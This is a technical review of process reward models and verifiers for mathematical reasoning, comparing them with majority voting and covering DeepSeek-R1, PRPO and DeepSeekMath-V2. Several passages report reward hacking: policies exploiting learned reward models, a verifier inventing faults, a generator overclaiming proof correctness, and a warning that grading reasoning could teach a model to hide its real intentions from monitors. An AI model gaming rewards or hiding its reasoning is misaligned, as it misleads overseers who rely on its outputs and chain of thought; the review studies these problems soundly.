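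Neither of the usual kinds of label works well for solutions in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they never cover the correction. Completion-based labels can mark an incorrect step as good if the model completing the solution fixes the mistake.

Gan and colleagues designed the break and repair probabilities of their PRM, Reasoning State Propagation, for solutions that recover. If step t breaks sound reasoning with probability αₜ and repairs unsound reasoning with probability βₜ, the probability gₜ that the reasoning is sound after it is:

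gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the three steps of a solution have break probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.05, and only the third step can repair an error, with probability β = 0.80. Starting from g₀ = 1, the score g goes to 0.98, then 0.10, then 0.81. We would reject this solution if we judged it by its lowest step score, but not if we judged it by the final value of g.

On average, this PRM improved on the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure its gain over voting. The new PRM also has a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, so modelling repairs may not explain all of the improvement. Its step labels come from PRM800K, which never labels a repair, so it has to learn what a repair looks like almost entirely from final answers.

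### Faults in the labels themselves

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which many of the experiments above used, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their first PRMs, trained on completion-based labels, did worse than majority voting. To find out why, they trained PRMs on different kinds of label and used each to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting averaged 66.2% over the seven benchmarks.

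| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | Gain over voting | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | −1.9 | 28.9 |
| Completions (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | −0.3 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | −0.9 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | −1.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, and it used the least training data, but it did worse at best-of-8 than the PRM trained on the team's own completion labels. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because best-of-N counts correct answers however the policy reached them. When they checked the policy's correct answers by hand, they found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of those on GSM8K and 43.4% of those on Omni-MATH. In ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels caught 38.2% of solutions with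 correct answers but flawed reasoning, compared with 22.2% for the PRM trained on completion labels. Catching these solutions can lower its best-of-N score.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the completions and the judge agreed on where its first error was, which cut a set of three million solutions to 1.5 million. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5 and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, which took the PRM from just below voting to just above it. The policy stayed the same, so bad labels, rather than the policy's strength, cause at least some failures to beat voting.

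Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step PRMs score lowest. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. If it usually falls on the final step, which contains the answer, the PRM is working much like an ORM. Across eleven PRMs, the share of solutions with the lowest score on the final step ranged from 9.1% to 54.6%, and it was above 40% for four of them, including Math-Shepherd.

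Some process reward models (PRMs) often give their lowest score to the final step of a solution. "The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" attributes this to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N. Labels estimated from completions can't be the whole cause, because a Qwen model trained on the same Math-Shepherd data scored the final step lowest only 9.8% of the time, against 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM. Some of these low final scores are also to be expected, since a mistake may well be in the last step.

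For a PRM with completion labels, scoring solutions by the last step can even work better, because the last score estimates the chance of a right answer from the whole solution. Multiplying the step scores of one such PRM gave 65.5%, while using only the last score gave 66.9%. The difference moved the PRM from below voting to above it, but last-step scoring makes no direct use of the scores for earlier steps.

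### A small and a large policy with the same verifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested their finished PRMs with a 7B and a 72B policy from the Qwen2.5-Math series. They had trained the PRMs on solutions from Qwen's mathematics models of both sizes, so both policies' solutions should have resembled the training data. If out-of-date training data were the main reason PRMs help stronger models less, these PRMs should have done about as well with the large policy as with the small one.

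The table shows points gained over voting with eight samples. The last two columns average the six mathematics tests and leave out MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and technology.

| Verifier | 7B policy, all seven tests | 72B policy, all seven tests | 7B policy, six tests | 72B policy, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
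| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +1.4 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +3.1 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen's 72B ORM | +2.7 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview comparing pairs | +1.4 | +0.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| Perfect selection (headroom) | +8.5 | +7.3 | +7.1 | +6.8 |

Across all seven tests combined, the 7B PRM does worse than voting with the 72B policy. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a 7B PRM struggles to supervise a 72B policy. But the loss comes almost entirely from MMLU STEM, where voting scores 84.9% and the PRM 76.4%. On the mathematics tests, the PRM scores a point higher than voting.

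The gain shrinks on the mathematics tests, but the headroom hardly changes, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain it. The 72B PRM captures 34% of the headroom with the 7B policy and 15% with the 72B policy. Relative size may explain part of this drop, because the PRM is ten times as large as the 7B policy but the same size as the 72B one. When the PRM and the policy are the same size, the share falls only from 21% at 7B to 15% at 72B. The gains used to calculate these shares differ by only 0.5 to 1.4 points between the two policies, so exactly how much of the drop is due to relative size is uncertain.

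QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same team, is the exception. It had no special training as a verifier but, like a generative PRM, could reason at length before judging. It compared two solutions at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight solutions, and it kept nearly all of its gain on the mathematics tests. However, when it marked each step right or wrong and the solution with the highest share of right steps won, it did half a point worse than voting with the small policy and about the same as voting with the large one. Ties may explain this, since many solutions probably had every step marked right. Either way, the tournament results support using a stronger judge but aren't evidence for step scores.

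Step labels also didn't clearly help among the trained verifiers. The 72B PRM and the 72B ORM are within half a point of each other in all four columns. On a partly different set of tests, with 64 samples from the 7B policy, the 72B ORM scored 60.5%, the 72B PRM 59.2%, voting 56.3% and the 7B PRM 56.1%.

### Training data from the right subject

The poor results on MMLU STEM suggest that mathematics PRMs don't transfer well to other subjects. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VersaPRM* on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in fourteen subjects, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. They then trained a PRM, also called VersaPRM, on about 84,000 of the same policy's solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions. A 70B Llama model that could see the right answers labelled the steps. From a manual check, they estimate that it labelled about 75% of the solutions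 correctly.

On law, weighted voting with VersaPRM beat plain voting by 7.9 points. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 1.3 points for a mathematics PRM from Qwen, but in their detailed results with 16 solutions per question, that PRM gains 0.35 points and Math-Shepherd gains 1.31. Whichever figure is right, the mathematics PRMs added almost nothing and suitable training data added a lot. There were only 145 law questions, so a gain of 7.9 points is about eleven questions.

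VersaPRM had the advantage of training on the policy's writing and the format of the questions as well as the subject. To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size. The PRM trained on the random sample worked better, and was slightly better even on mathematics, so familiarity with the format can't explain all of VersaPRM's advantage.

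Law was also a favorable example. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports that across nine subjects far from mathematics, VersaPRM gained an average of 2.2 points over voting, and mathematics PRMs gained 0.5. *ContextPRM* raised the average gain to 6.5 points with the same training solutions by using stricter labels, which moved the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions, and by training the PRM to judge whether each step follows from the one before. Neither change did much by itself. So the labels and the training method can matter as much as having solutions from the right subject.

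All of these gains are for an 8B policy. Zeng and colleagues also tried VersaPRM on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the law questions, with 16 samples per question, and report a "slight but noticeable" improvement over voting. They conclude that reasoning models can still benefit from PRMs. They may be right, but a slight gain on 145 questions would also be expected if PRMs helped reasoning models less. VersaPRM was trained on the 8B model's solutions, so we can't tell from this test whether the gain was small because R1 is stronger or because its writing was unfamiliar to VersaPRM.

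### Getting more out of the same scores

A PRM might also lose to voting because people use its scores badly. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, worked out how to combine votes and scores. They assume that solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. The best rule is then a weighted vote in which a solution with PRM score s gets the weight:

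w = log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Here q is the policy's chance of answering this question correctly and m is the number of different candidate answers. The first term measures how much more common the score is among right solutions than wrong ones. The second measures the weight a vote from this policy should get before considering the score. If the PRM's scores carry no information, the first term is zero and every solution gets the same weight, which is majority voting as long as q is higher than the chance of any particular wrong answer.

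Unlike in ordinary weighted voting, a weight can be negative, so a solution with a low enough score counts against its own answer. Suppose four solutions with scores of 0.30 each give a wrong answer, and two with scores of 0.55 each give the right one. Ordinary weighted voting picks the wrong answer by 1.20 to 1.10. Kuang and colleagues use a simpler weight in practice, log[s / (1 − s)] − log[b / (1 − b)], which is negative for scores below a threshold b. With b = 0.4, the totals are −1.8 for the wrong answer and 1.2 for the right one.

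The formula also implies that the PRM's scores should have less influence as the policy gets stronger, even if the PRM is exactly as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the policy's votes become more informative. With five candidate answers and q = 0.4, a solution counts against its answer if its score is at least 2.7 times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones. With q = 0.9, the score must be 36 times as common. Retraining the PRM can't remove this kind of shrinkage, though a more discriminating PRM could offset some of it.

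Kuang and colleagues chose b separately for each pair of policy and PRM, using 100 labelled questions from MATH-500, and tested on the rest. On average, their method matched ordinary weighted voting with 21.3% of the computation, and on MATH with 37.1%. Such large savings can reflect only a small gain in accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly with more samples. The table averages the results for five PRMs on MATH-500 with 112 samples.

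| Policy | Majority voting | Ordinary weighted voting | With threshold b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.3% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 52.7% | 55.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.0% | 59.6% | 60.1% |

The threshold helps only the weakest of the first three policies, which are all ordinary. Choosing a good PRM matters more. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone beats voting by 8.3, 2.9 and 2.0 points, though the gain still shrinks as the policy improves.

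The two DeepSeek policies are small distilled reasoning models, and with that PRM they gain 10.6 and 8.3 points over voting. These gains are not strong evidence that PRMs help reasoning models, because voting scores far below the 92.4% that Liu and colleagues report for a distilled 7B model with a single sample. A length limit may have cut off many solutions here, and a PRM can gain a lot just by giving unfinished solutions low scores.

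### Step rewards from a weaker model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that PRMs can keep up with stronger policies without step labels from ever stronger models. They reward a step for progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. To measure that chance, they have a second model, the "prover", finish the solution several times from before the step and several times from after it.

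A very strong prover is a poor choice. In one of their examples, the policy must solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. A good step subtracts the second equation from twice the first, which gives x = 1. A bad step claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25, which is false. A very strong prover spots the mistake and solves the problem after either step, so both steps get a reward of zero. A weaker prover succeeds only after the good step, so its reward distinguishes the two. Completion labels have the same repair problem, which gets worse as the completer gets stronger.

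Setlur and colleagues state the condition for a useful prover as a theorem about one small update in reinforcement learning. The policy's improvement is at least a positive constant times the sum of two quantities:

- Separation: how much the prover's progress rewards vary across the steps the policy might take (their variance).
- Alignment: the average product of the prover's progress rewards and the policy's own.

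Alignment is negative if the prover tends to do better after steps that make the policy do worse. The theorem guarantees an improvement as long as separation outweighs any negative alignment.

In an invented example, every model picks each of two possible steps half the time. The policy succeeds 60% of the time after the good step and 50% after the bad one, so its own progress values are +0.05 and −0.05.

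| Prover | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Separation | Alignment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 99% | 97% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Weaker than the policy | 50% | 10% | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| Weaker and misaligned | 10% | 20% | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0 |

The second prover solves far fewer problems than the policy does, but it is much the best guide to which step to take.

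Setlur and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, as policies. They trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress rewards, then guided beam search with these predictions and an estimate of the policy's own chance of success. This beam search beat best-of-N with an ORM by about 10 points for the two smaller policies and 8 for the largest. The paper's figures for the computation saved vary, but the saving is always smallest for the 27B policy. For that policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

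Training the 2B and 9B policies by reinforcement learning with the verifiers also gave accuracies more than 7 points higher than rewarding final answers alone. The 2B model was the best prover for both policies. The policies soon outperformed their provers, but the rewards kept helping even though the verifier wasn't retrained. So a verifier whose labels come from an older and weaker model isn't necessarily out of date.

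None of this shows an advantage over majority voting, because the baseline for selection is an ORM. The main comparison also changes both the search method and the verifier. When both verifiers were used for best-of-N with the 9B policy, the new verifier was about 4 points better. The theorem assumes that the progress values are known exactly, and the policies are ordinary 2024 models that don't reason at length.

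### How much better verifiers recover

Much of the reported progress in PRMs is over older PRMs rather than over voting. On the six mathematics tests, Qwen's 7B PRM beats the Math-Shepherd PRM by 3.3 points with the 7B policy and 2.2 with the 72B policy. More than half of each gain only makes up for Math-Shepherd scoring below voting, so Qwen's PRM beats voting by 1.5 and 1.0 points. Better labels therefore make the PRM better than voting at both policy sizes, but its advantage is still smaller with the stronger policy.

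For reasoning models, out-of-date verifiers probably explain more. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ReasonFlux-PRM, which was designed for long chains of thought, did not beat voting, but TrajSelector, which was trained on the policy's own solutions, did. Since TrajSelector learned from final answers, its success is better evidence for matching verifiers to the policy than for labelling steps. To find out whether step labels add anything, someone would have to train a PRM and an ORM on the same reasoning model's solutions and compare both with voting.

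## Step-level judgement in frontier training and mathematical proof

DeepSeek says it trained R1 without a PRM partly because retraining one each time the policy improves takes time and computation. R1 was among the strongest models of early 2025, so its success is a good argument that frontier training can do without step rewards, mainly on problems with short answers that a program can check. Proofs have no such answer, and DeepSeek later trained a verifier for them.

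### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM

DeepSeek used simple rules to reward R1 on reasoning tasks, with a program that compared the final answer with an answer key or ran the model's code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team avoided neural reward models for these tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because a policy can learn to exploit them in large-scale training. The main choice was therefore between rules and learned judges rather than between judging whole solutions and judging individual steps.

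DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using rule-based rewards, and its accuracy on AIME24 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one sample per problem.

The team also lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, with three objections:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
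- A policy trained against a PRM "inevitably" learns to exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates the process.

In the same passage, the team concedes that a PRM has "a good ability to rerank the top-N responses" and can help with guided search, but says these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation a PRM needs during large-scale reinforcement learning. The team adds that its failures don't mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

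There are no figures for these experiments, so we can't tell whether the PRM added nothing or just too little to justify the extra computation. They tested a PRM as a training reward, so they are not evidence against using one to choose among finished solutions. A PRM had little left to add on AIME24, though, because in DeepSeek's own tests a perfect selector could have solved only one more problem than majority voting did.

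### What outcome rewards can do in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder than learning from steps. They treat a solution as H steps, each with its own reward, and the rewards add up to a total between 0 and 1. Process data records the reward for every step, while outcome data records only the total.

Their method fills in the missing step rewards. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose totals come closest to the recorded totals, as measured by squared error. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function estimates the average total reward of any new policy with an error of at most a constant times:

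H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded solutions and K is the number of candidate functions. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which any step, in any situation, is more likely under the new policy than under the policy that produced the data.

Suppose a task consists of twenty choices between two options, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The old policy picks the better option half the time, and the new one picks it 90% of the time. No single choice is more than 1.8 times as likely under the new policy, so C is 1.8. But a sequence of twenty better choices is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely. The theorem shows that the error with outcome labels depends on C, as it usually does with process data, rather than on the much larger ratio for whole sequences, even though each outcome label describes a whole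 sequence.

Any algorithm designed for step rewards can therefore learn from outcomes instead, with an additional error of about this size, provided the data cover every policy the algorithm might produce.

This is a strong result, but it leaves a lot open in practice because the "situation" in a language model is normally the whole text so far. Two solutions that differ in their first step never reach the same situation again, so C for the last step is as large as the factor for the whole solution, which would be 127,000 in the example. Guarantees for process data also depend on C, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but neither guarantee would be of much use.

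The two kinds of data are also equivalent only "up to polynomial factors in horizon", meaning up to some power of H. To keep the earlier bound constant, n has to grow with H³, so solutions with ten times as many steps would need a thousand times as much data. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much lower. But if solutions have 100 steps, the theorem allows for step labels being 100 times as data-efficient as outcome labels. It therefore doesn't conflict with Lightman and colleagues' finding that step labels worked better than outcome labels on the same solutions.

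The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If the outcome is a correct final answer, the last step could earn the entire reward, even if an earlier step is false. A model could therefore learn to earn this reward without learning to recognise sound reasoning. The theorem also bounds only the error in the total, so the estimated reward for each step could still be wrong.

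In a second result, on step rewards estimated from completions, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the change in a policy's chance of success at each step is an optimal process reward, whichever policy is used to measure it. Rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5 and three steps raise it to 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The changes add up to 0.5, and a useless step would add nothing. If each step instead earned the chance of success after it, a useless step at 0.9 would add 0.9, so the policy could gain by padding its solutions.

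This fits Setlur and colleagues' use of progress rewards, including those measured with weaker models. However, a reward with the right optimum may still be slow to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice comes from "algorithmic limitations", which a developer choosing a reward has to deal with.

### Step rewards in smaller training runs

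In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report that every process reward they tried failed. They trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on two kinds of synthetic problem. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of equations. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half the problems can't be solved from the information given, and the model has to recognise this.

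They divided solutions into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit tags. They took the rewards from a language model acting as a judge, from the known values of intermediate variables, and from measures of the policy's uncertainty. They also tried several ways of combining step and outcome rewards. They report, without giving figures, that none of these gave a useful learning signal for any model on either dataset. Bad labels can't easily explain all the failures, because a program can check intermediate values exactly.

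But outcome rewards did badly too. On the price problems, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is the correct answer to exactly half of those problems. The training method was GRPO, which DeepSeek also used for R1. GRPO compares each sample's reward with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose samples are all equally wrong.

Adding a correct worked solution to each group raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99.3% on these problems and improved the other two models less. A worked solution gives the model more information about the steps than an outcome reward does, so the study is evidence that step rewards are hard to design, but not that information about steps is useless. It also has little bearing on frontier models, since all three models were small.

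Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) had more success combining the two kinds of reward in *PRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score the steps. PRPO rescales each segment's PRM score and adds it to an outcome reward shared by the whole solution. The table compares PRPO with two other ways of using PRM scores, on 500 test problems with one answer each.

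| Training reward | 1.5B policy | Gain over outcome only | 7B policy | Gain over outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 61.2% | – | 69.8% | – |
| Outcome plus average PRM score | 64.0% | 2.8 | 71.0% | 1.2 |
| PURE, which relies on the lowest PRM score | 64.2% | 3.0 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 3.2 | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| PRPO and average PRM score | 66.0% | 4.8 | 70.6% | 0.8 |

All four methods help both policies, but they help the larger one less. PRPO removes about 8% of the smaller policy's errors and 7% of the larger one's, so its benefit shrinks mostly because the larger policy makes fewer errors. For the other three methods, the share of errors removed falls more clearly. These differences are small, since one point is five problems. The PRM is also much larger than the smaller policy but the same size as the larger one. Still, the pattern is similar to what happens when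 a PRM selects among finished solutions.

Ding and colleagues' results also support some of DeepSeek's objections. Accuracy depended heavily on how a step was defined. PRPO divides a solution at five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. When the 1.5B policy was trained with evenly divided solutions instead, its accuracy was 29.8%, down from 49.8% before training. With random divisions, it was 2.4%.

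Training a 7B policy on step rewards alone also failed, with responses getting shorter until they were meaningless. Ding and colleagues suggest this happens when a solution has many early steps with below-average scores. Each of these steps lowers the probability of the text that leads to a good later step, and one good step can't make up for this. In PRPO, the outcome reward counteracts the effect.

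The PRM also increased the time per training step for the 1.5B policy from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, even though it ran on eight additional GPUs. The relative overhead would be lower for a larger policy, but only if a 7B PRM were still good enough to judge its steps.

Developers may also avoid grading a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the absence of step rewards from a frontier model's training doesn't prove that they don't work. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model could learn to hide its real reasons, which would make dangerous intentions harder to spot in its chain of thought. DeepSeek tried to limit interference with R1's reasoning by applying its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, although its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too.

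### Training a verifier for proofs

Neither majority voting nor the rules DeepSeek used for R1 can be applied to proofs. The R1 team acknowledges that even a language model comparing responses with a reference works best when the answer is a phrase or a sentence.

One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check every inference. The Seed-Prover system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) this way. A person or a model still has to read proofs written in ordinary language.

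Ten months after R1, DeepSeek trained a model to do that. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

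The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a grade. It learns by reinforcement learning. If it uses the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the human grade and s′ is the verifier's grade.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing its faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, and used these grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the faults are real and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

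The next stage trains a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's grade as the reward. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The self-checking that reasoning models learn from final-answer rewards evidently isn't enough for proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore also reward the generator for assessing itself accurately. The proof's grade makes up 76% of the reward. The self-assessment makes up the other 24%, based on how close the self-assigned grade is to the verifier's and whether the analysis is sound.

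The table works out the highest possible reward in several cases.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward for the proof | Reward for self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator receives more reward for admitting that its proof has failed than for claiming that the failed proof is correct, but it receives the most for finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

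### Keeping the verifier up to date

As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and a single analysis may miss them. Shao and colleagues therefore run the verifier many times on each new proof. The meta-verifier then checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If none of the reported faults is confirmed, it gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians. The labels serve as new training data for the verifier.

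In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

Suppose a verifier detects a particular flaw in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will detect it 97% of the time, but a majority will do so only about 0.1% of the time. This may explain an apparent conflict with Pandit and colleagues, who found that repeated checking barely helped when they took a majority vote over up to 16 judgements of each step by gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Repeated checking seems to need a way to confirm rare objections, which a majority vote discards. Even then, it can't reveal a flaw that the verifier never detects.

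This method might solve the problem of out-of-date verifiers. It relies on the assumption that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and will remain so as the proofs get harder.

### Results on proof competitions

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and checks each one by writing 64 analyses of it. It then revises the best proofs using the faults it found, stopping when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The same model writes and checks the proofs. Mathematicians graded the final ones.

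| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the model's 118 out of 120 on that Putnam exam exceeded the highest human score of 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

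These results show that a learned verifier can be part of a very strong proof-writing system, but not how much it contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't report a version trained without it. In their comparison of single attempts at 91 easier problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they graded the proofs with their own verifier, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to get high scores from it.

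The generative verifier judges individual steps but learns mostly from labels on whole proofs, so whether this counts as step-level supervision depends on which of the two one considers. Mathematicians gave each proof a single grade, and the generator gets a single reward per proof, as it would from an ORM. But the verifier is instructed to go through the key steps and explain whether each is right, and the meta-verifier penalises it for reporting faults that don't exist.

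This is consistent with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, which suggests that labels on whole solutions can be enough. However, the label here is a mathematician's grade rather than a match with an answer key. A mathematician can only grade a proof by checking its steps, so the grade already includes step-level judgement. DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence for training models to check reasoning, and much weaker evidence for PRMs that score each step separately.

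DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning because they were exploitable and needed retraining, but it later used one for proofs and kept retraining it.

### How well models judge the steps of proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit et al.) tests this ability directly, using human step labels on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Since 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, a verifier usually can't succeed by remembering the answer. The table gives F1 scores for judging every step and for finding the first error. Random guessing would score 50 on the first task.

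| Verifier | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 22.4 | 28.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained without a PRM, beats every PRM on both tasks. The PRMs are small or old compared with GPT-5, so this result doesn't show how well a new PRM could do. But in late 2025, prompting a strong reasoning model would have been a better way to check steps than using one of these PRMs.

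The weaker generative verifiers fail because they accept nearly everything. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models, accepted a step in which Gemini had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. It also accepted a proof by cases from which Claude had omitted a case.

Asking a verifier to judge every step can make it better at finding errors. When Pandit and colleagues did this instead of asking directly for the first error, GPT-5's F1 at finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Results for other models were mixed, but they conclude that the most capable models benefited most, which would mean that judging every step helps more as verifiers get stronger.

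### Whether checking a proof is easier than writing one

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models judge its own solutions. For nearly every problem, the model correctly judged a larger share of the steps than it had correctly written. They see this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

A model can verify more steps correctly than it writes and still be an unreliable checker, though. A verifier that accepts every step already matches the share of steps written correctly. A verifier does better than that whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. On the whole benchmark, where 58% of steps are correct, Claude misses more than half of the wrong steps but still judges about 75% of all steps correctly.

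A better test is how much a verifier would raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct. The next table shows what share of accepted solutions would be correct for a weaker and a stronger policy. It is based on Pandit and colleagues' acceptance rates for whole solutions, which count a solution as accepted only if the verifier accepts every step.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy after filtering, if 20% are correct | Accuracy after filtering, if 80% are correct |
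|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 6% | 77% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 20% | 52% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 41% | 37% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 56% | 22% | 39% | 91% |

GPT-5 would add 57 points for the weaker policy and 18 for the stronger one, but it would remove a larger share of the stronger policy's errors. The PRM would add 19 and 11 points, respectively, but would discard nearly half of the correct solutions. These gains are large compared with those on short-answer problems, mainly because the baseline is an unchecked proof rather than a majority vote.

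The calculation assumes that a verifier catches the same share of errors from both policies. The stronger policy's gain would be smaller if its errors were harder to catch, as they were in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek's retraining is meant to prevent this, but Shao and colleagues don't report how the verifier's error rates changed as the generator improved. To find out whether proof checking helps stronger policies less, someone would have to measure those rates for several generations of the same policy, with mathematicians grading the proofs.
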